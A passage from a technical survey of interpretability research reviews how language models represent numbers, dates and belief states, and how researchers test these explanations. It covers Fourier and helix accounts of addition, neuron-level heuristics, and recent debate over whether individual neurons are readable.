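Matching the network's accuracy shows what information is sufficient, but not how the network uses it. Benamira and colleagues' hand-built distinguisher and Gohr's network agreed on 97.6% of five-round pairs, compared with the roughly 87% expected if their errors were independent. But some real pairs look random to any good method, so part of the extra agreement would occur even between unrelated methods. The hand-built distinguisher also tries thousands of possible keys for every pair, whereas the network processes each pair once without guessing keys. Bao and colleagues' slower distinguisher needs 32.5 gigabytes of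 memory, over a thousand times as much as the network, so the two can't store the information in the same way.

The evidence from tracing is stronger on this point. Tao and colleagues found where the steps take place and predicted which digits would lose accuracy when they blocked part of the attention. But they did not build a working predictor from their description, so they don't know how much of the network's accuracy it would reproduce. The description also lacks detail about the higher digits, which could matter a great deal because one wrong digit makes the whole prediction wrong.

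Trying to match a network by hand can still reveal something that researchers didn't know. Bao and colleagues trained networks on nine-round Speck with pairs whose keys also differed in a chosen way. One network reached 77.3%, while their hand-built method reached 75.7%. To explain the gap, they examined how Speck derives its round keys and found that, for the keys in this experiment, one bit of the last round key was always 1 and therefore hid nothing. In a similar experiment without this leak, a network had reached 75.4%. When they fixed one bit of the last round key there and retrained the network, it did almost as well as the first one.

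## Does the same mathematics appear when language models do arithmetic?

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and the addition they learn is usually not the modular addition studied in the small networks. Circles suit modular addition because its sums wrap around, which ordinary sums such as 36 + 59 = 95 do not. Researchers have still found wave-like representations of numbers in language models. In most of their experiments, each number is short enough to be a single token, the unit in which the model processes text, and the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

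### Slow waves and fast waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They also turned the activity of intermediate layers into predictions, which were often within 10 of the right answer well before the layers where they became exact.

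The researchers then wrote each layer's contribution to the logits as a sum of waves over the possible answers. Slow waves raise the logits of all numbers of roughly the right size, while fast waves raise the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by the wave's period. For example, if the answer is even, a wave of period 2 raises the logit of every even number. The slow waves don't have to peak exactly at the answer, because the fast ones separate it from its neighbours.

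Removing one kind of wave at a time showed that the model needs both, and that different layers supply them. Fast waves here are those that repeat at least once every ten numbers or so:

| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

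GPT-2-XL had learned these waves from text. A network of the same design that learned addition from random weights developed none. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model. The modular addition networks did develop waves from random weights. The difference may arise because a network can greatly reduce its loss on ordinary addition by estimating the size of the answer.

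The periods also differ. In the networks trained modulo 113, the key frequencies changed with the random seed. In the embeddings of several pretrained language models, the strongest periods included 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which all divide 10 evenly and so suggest a link to decimal notation. Any quantity that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it must be a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Finding these periods therefore shows that a model represents last digits, but not how it adds them.

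### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more complete account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They propose that each model represents a number a by its size and its position on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

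$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right)^{\top}$$

The matrix C turns these nine values into the thousands of values the model holds at that position in the text. With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a curve that circles a line while moving along it. To add two numbers, the model builds the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this method as the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

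For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles add up as follows, ignoring whole turns:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The circles can't separate 95 from 195, so the straight part of the helix has to. If each circle contributes a cosine of equal weight and the correct answer is 95, then 95 scores 4, 94 and 96 score only 1.12, and 85 and 105 score 3.81. A model that works this way should therefore make errors of exactly 10, and GPT-J does. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the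 obvious explanation that the model fails to carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on one sum, recorded its activity at the first number, and inserted this into a run with a different first number. On average, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the helix formula's version of the activity raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. The figure was 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms, and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activity varies most, even though those directions were not restricted to any formula. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any arrangement of the numbers.

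In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The model needed only about 1% of the neurons to answer 80% of the test sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves and straight lines, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

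However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, in which they expect the MLPs to use the angle-addition identities. A helix for a + b is weak evidence for the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with the angle of a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that the Clock arises naturally even in small networks. The helix for a + b also explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than that of the other two.

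One argument for representing numbers on circles is that circles tolerate imprecision. The numbers in GPT-J lie very close to a straight line (a line explains 99.7% of the variance), but adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

### Many neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers. In their account, many neurons each follow a simple rule and add a little to the logits of the answers that fit it.

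The running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons are active when one operand has a certain property, such as being even, and pass this information to later layers. None of these conditions identifies 158 by itself, but 158 meets more of them than other candidate answers do.

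About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of the effect. Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama-3-8B and sorted them by the inputs that activate them. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the inputs that activated it most strongly had an overlap of more than 60% with the rule's inputs. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. They had chosen the kinds of rule by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

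Switching neurons off gives better evidence that the rules predict which neurons matter for which sums. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other sums. Accuracy also fell much further when they chose which neurons to switch off using only a sum's numbers and its answer than when they switched off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

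They also predicted that the model would fail on sums covered by too few rules. In fact, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no earlier method that the rules replaced. This looks unlike grokking, where a general solution replaces a memorised one. But the analysis starts with the version saved at step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, so the rules could have replaced another method before then.

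### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another as it adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) explains that two paths run in parallel, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper on this work, describes the second path as a lookup table. One feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5.

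The estimate can be rough, as long as it narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers that include the answer. If the first path narrows it to the numbers from 88 to 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5. No step has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already includes the carry.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by predicting answers, so its description is poor evidence of its method. The tracing is much better evidence, but a trace of one sum doesn't show how many other sums the model handles this way.

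### Weekdays and months

Calendar questions are closer to modular addition, because weekdays repeat every seven days and months every twelve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days and the months in order around circles. They tested the models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

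| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles too, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activity for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the layer's activity with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity with the other day's. Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the day in the question.

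Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate around the circle, which is how Nanda and colleagues' network adds.

The MLP of layer 18 combines the two inputs at the last position in the prompt. The circle of months is still present at the word "August" in that layer, but no circle for the answer appears reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the opposite direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that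 were 100 too high.

This second test separates the two hypotheses well because counting three months or fifteen months forward from the same month gives the same answer. A model that rotated around a twelve-month circle would treat the two questions alike, but the inserted activity produced two different numbers, 12 apart. Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, it represented the correct sum internally in 63% of the tests and presumably failed to convert it to a month.

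Both research groups also found that their models were very bad at explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. For calendar questions, this model adds using waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary numbers, rather than the periods of 7 or 12 expected from the small networks.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the space between two days represents the time of day. But in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that explicit clock times shift a day by 6.3° at most, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity around the circle hardly changed the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside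 the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The helix and the two paths split 36 + 59 in nearly the same way. The straight part of the helix and its largest circle give the size of the answer, and the smaller circles give the last digit. Zhou and colleagues' slow and fast waves split the problem the same way. A feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 repeats every ten numbers in each input, so a Fourier analysis would show it as waves.

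Many of the rules described by Nikankin and colleagues also fit this account. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps determine the answer's size, and one that responds to even numbers helps determine its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The disagreement is about whether the neurons implement a loose collection of rules or parts of one calculation.

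Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence on this because they studied neurons and circles together. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that add numbers, hours, weekdays and months. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron is active at regular intervals, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output points in a direction on the circle with the same period.

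When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, the outputs of its period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2 on a circle, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. One of the period-5 neurons responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5 and to added numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Although this neuron looks like a memorised rule by itself, it helps its group compute an angle, much as many imprecise neurons do in Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks.

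The model may also use these neurons to multiply quantities that depend on different inputs, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth function similar to ReLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. For calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds to the starting point and the other to the added number. For ordinary addition, both sums in every neuron respond to both inputs, so their separate roles are less clear.

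Layer 18 of this model is therefore better described as doing one coordinated calculation than as applying a set of unrelated rules. The evidence doesn't extend to the thousands of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied, most of which are in other layers. Some of those neurons may convert a sum into an answer, a stage that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse.

### One digit at a time

Models that read and write each digit as a separate token can't look up 36 as a single point on a helix. They also write the leftmost digit first, so they must compute whether there will be a carry before writing the digits that cause it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers.

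They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity called the carry potential. For a given column, this is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. Rounding it down gives the carry. For 36 + 59, the tens column adds up to 8 and its carry potential is (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so the first digit of the answer is 8 + 1 = 9.

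A small error in estimating the carry potential does no harm when the true value is 1.5. For 36 + 53, the true value is 0.9, and an overestimate of 0.1 would turn 89 into 99. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen's mistakes are concentrated where the carry potential is near a whole number. In the final layer, the model's activity forms a cluster for each digit, which divides into smaller clusters by carry. Wrong answers tend to lie in the gaps between clusters. Much of the evidence for this arrangement comes from projecting the activity into two dimensions, which can distort distances, but the concentration of mistakes near whole numbers doesn't depend on the projection.

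GPT-J's mistakes in addition did not follow the pattern of carries, whereas Qwen's did. These findings are compatible because the two models receive numbers in different forms, but an explanation of addition in one language model may not apply to another.

### How much each explanation covers

In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. The existing explanations cover different parts of it, and their scores measure different things:

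| Study | Test | Result | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace the inputs of important neurons in GPT-J with formulas | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs | How the model builds the helix for the sum |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Keep only the identified parts of Llama-3-8B | 96% on a scale based on the right answer's logit | About 9% of the important neurons |
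| Feucht and colleagues | Keep only 28 of the neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B | 86% accuracy, down from 95% | How the model turns sums into months or days |

The 96% compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it can be high even when the model predicts a different answer. It also shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the model, not that simple rules describe what those parts do. The 86% applies to a single layer and leaves the rest of the model intact. None of these results is as strong as the one for the modular addition network, where replacing the logits entirely with a formula reduced the loss.

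Multiplication is harder to explain than addition. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix reproduced 66% of the effect of copying all the activity at that number, while the nine directions of greatest variation reproduced 85%. So the activity must contain something useful for multiplication that the helix leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues' rules extend to multiplication, but roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone. Neither study found an equivalent of the discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition in the small networks.

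## Do the findings hold for data without an exact rule?

Arithmetic in language models is a fairly easy test of whether results from small networks carry over, because a sum still has one right answer. Ordinary prose, photographs and molecules are harder tests. Three things could carry over to such data: the algorithms that small networks use, the way those networks learn, and the methods researchers use to study them.

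### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found curved representations of numbers outside arithmetic tasks. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model receives only tokens, with no information about their lengths, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example, lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so it belongs on a new line.

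The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the model's activity for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix.

The curve keeps different counts reasonably distinct in only six dimensions. On a straight line, keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart would make the vector for 150 enormously longer than the vector for 1, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this six-dimensional part of the activity, the loss rose a lot only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

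The line's width has its own curve. In the activity that all parts of the model share, the two curves are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 (1 means the same direction). One attention head rotates them so that each count points in almost exactly the same direction as a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads use different offsets, so the sum of the heads' outputs differs between the two cases.

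This has a lot in common with modular addition. Rotation turns a comparison of two numbers into a comparison of directions, and several ambiguous signals combine into a reliable one, much as the key frequencies do. But the heads measure the gap between two numbers rather than adding them, and nothing wraps around at a modulus. The curve's ripples come from fitting many values into few dimensions, whereas the small networks' waves reflect the structure of the task. So the model represents and compares numbers in a way similar to the small networks, but it does not use the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

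Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to construct what they call a visual illusion. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to the string @@, which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting @@ into the aluminium example disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, although it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but they predicted the disruption by studying the large model itself, not from anything learned on a small task.

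The example also includes an exact quantity. Although no rule determines the next word, the number of characters in a line is exact, so the researchers could label every token with the right count. Their geometric account covers the counting and most of the comparison. They relied on a list of features and the connections between them to explain how the model chooses the word itself.

### Predicting a random process

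Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied a case between exact rules and natural data. They trained transformers on sequences from known random processes, where the next token is often uncertain but the probability of each possible token can be calculated exactly.

One example is a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching midway and sees a 1 can't tell whether it was the fixed 1 or the random digit, though the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If another 1 follows, the first must have been fixed and the second random, so the next digit has to be 0.

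A belief state is the list of probabilities for each state the process could be in. If η is the current list, as a row of numbers, and the next token is x, the new list is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry (i, j) of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and produces x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

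Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. For example, the third digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the first two are 01 or 10. But if the first two are 01, the fourth is always 0, while if they are 10, the fourth is 1 three times out of four. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token could treat the two cases alike.

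Shai and colleagues predicted what a network's activity should look like if it tracks belief states. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. They trained a transformer on this process and used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional activity that best matched the predicted points. The activity in that plane closely resembled the fractal. When they shuffled the predicted points among the inputs, the regression put everything near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from just any data. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%.

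They then tried a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The pattern was missing from the final layer but appeared when they combined the activity of all layers.

Predicting such an unusual shape before looking for it is more impressive than explaining it afterwards. But the test requires knowing the process that generated the data. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind a newspaper article, so for ordinary text there are no predicted points to compare with the activity. The regression also doesn't show how the network updates its belief states, only that it represents them.

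So far, the evidence that the findings transfer is more about geometry than algorithms. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did not use the small networks' method on calendar questions, which are probably the closest equivalent to modular addition in ordinary language. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Shai and colleagues looked for the cosets and matrices that explain permutation networks.

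### Grokking on images, text and molecules

Liu and colleagues had to use far fewer training examples and larger starting weights than usual to produce grokking on natural data. For images of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 to 1,000. The network quickly fitted those 1,000 images, but its accuracy on new ones improved much later.

The effect was weaker for film reviews. With 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000, without a sharp jump. For molecules, with 200 examples and starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. With standard starting weights, none of the three tasks showed grokking.

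Their explanation is that many networks with large weights can fit the training data, but only those with weights of about the right overall size generalise. A network that starts with weights that are too large soon fits its examples and then has little reason to change, apart from weight decay. If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the overall size from $w_0$ to the right size $w_c$, the delay is roughly

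$$t\approx\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this relationship in a small experiment where one network learned to imitate another. Weight decay can't fully explain the delay, however, because the molecule network grokked without it. They infer that something else in training must have had the same effect.

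They also suggest why exact tasks show grokking without these changes. A poor representation of handwritten digits might lower accuracy from 100% to 95%, but a poor representation of the numbers in an addition task reduces accuracy to chance. The standard starting weights also become effectively too large once the network has found a good representation.

These experiments show that the delay can occur on tasks without an exact rule, but only under unusual conditions. With the full set of film reviews, training and test error vary with weight size in similar ways, so Liu and colleagues' mechanism can't produce a delay. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the weights but did not identify a hidden algorithm in their image or text networks, so a late jump in accuracy doesn't show that one has replaced a memorised solution. The phases that Nanda and colleagues described have not been tested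 in these networks.

### What replaces the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform worked on modular addition because researchers could list every input and put the numbers in a meaningful order. Researchers can do neither with text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token passages, and no operation moves from one word to the next the way adding 1 moves from 5 to 6. Even multiplication, which does have such an order, looked patternless until researchers sorted the numbers by their logarithms.

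Researchers who study language models therefore take a sample of text and either look for a quantity they already suspect is there or let an algorithm search for patterns. A probe looks for a suspected quantity by predicting it from the model's activity. Among the methods that search for patterns, principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and sparse dictionaries, such as the sparse autoencoders described earlier, break the activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time.

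Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching on the line-breaking task, but made little progress because they didn't know what to look for. They hadn't distinguished the character count in the current line from the width of the text, and didn't expect to find the width only at line breaks. They found the clues they needed in a dictionary of ten million features. Ten of these features respond to overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. Dozens of others seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers understood their roles only after testing them on text with known widths.

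So the search began with natural data but ended with an artificial dataset and exact labels. Gurnee and colleagues call their geometric analysis "an existence proof more than a general recipe". The analysis took researchers a lot of time and suits known quantities that vary continuously, such as a count. It would be much harder to apply to a concept nobody knows how to measure.

Ablation and patching have transferred better because they don't require a list of all inputs, but their results can be harder to interpret in large models. In a mixture of experts, for example, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that changing the activity in one layer can change which groups later layers use, and that this effect is difficult to separate from the direct effect of the change. Compact proofs of accuracy face a more basic obstacle because they need a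 rule that determines the right answer for each input.

### Simplified descriptions on unfamiliar inputs

A description that fits a sample of inputs can also fail outside it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that learned to match brackets. After "([]", for instance, the only correct closing bracket is ")". The training strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep.

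To choose a closing bracket, the network's second layer attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that control this attention by keeping only the directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. On familiar arrangements of brackets, keeping four directions left nearly all predictions unchanged. On new arrangements, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version differed from it considerably.

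On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was about 75% accurate. A version with eight directions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. When the researchers instead forced the layer to attend to a single bracket, the model was slightly more accurate than the original on deep strings, so anyone using this version to predict the original's mistakes would have expected too few.

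Bracket matching follows an exact rule, so the messiness of natural data didn't cause these failures. The problem is that researchers can't check every string, whereas they can test a simplified modular addition network on every possible input. This limit already applies to tasks much simpler than ordinary text.

The problem also appeared in larger networks that learned to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was no lower on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap between languages was larger when the network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on another language.

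One explanation is that a direction can account for little of the variation in familiar data but still matter for new data. If so, a high share of variance explained is weak evidence of how well a simplification works on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time in fairly small networks, so it is unclear how large the problem would be for a full explanation of a large model.

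### Are the neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

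Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and expanded from it. For example, during training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" began to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

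In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The comparison is rough because the models and tools differ. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how weak activity is treated and what counts as a single job.

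*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict their behaviour. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activity from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

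These tests are better than asking whether a label sounds plausible. But random text is an easy comparison, because most passages are unrelated to any given neuron. A harder test would use passages that resemble the description but don't activate the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

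*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, gives a less encouraging picture of scale. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues accepted in their own test. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. By comparison, the entire hidden layer of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network has 512 neurons. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma model would require describing how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

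inneratom-ai also found that in two mixtures of experts, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. That check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends less on the token. A test of the 90% estimate is also still to come.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

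### The state of the methods in late 2026

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is much more cautious than Cammarata's essay. They conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, and that tools which work on familiar data can become much less reliable when the data change. Probes need little computing but give only a coarse understanding, while tracing circuits in the largest models can take an impractical amount of computing. They also call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

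Some of their concerns are about methods that Cammarata wants to replace, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder may contain features that the original model lacks or miss ones that it has, so the original might have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the autoencoder. Studying neurons directly would avoid this problem.

A short description of a neuron would not solve the problem that Friedman and colleagues found, because it is also a simplification. testingthewaters recalls that one original reason for reverse-engineering language models was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in those situations, and results on ordinary text can't show whether it does.

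Barez and colleagues also propose using toy models with known mechanisms, and artificial tasks with known circuits, as shared benchmarks for interpretability methods. Researchers could then test whether a method recovers the right mechanism before applying it to a model where they can't check the answer.
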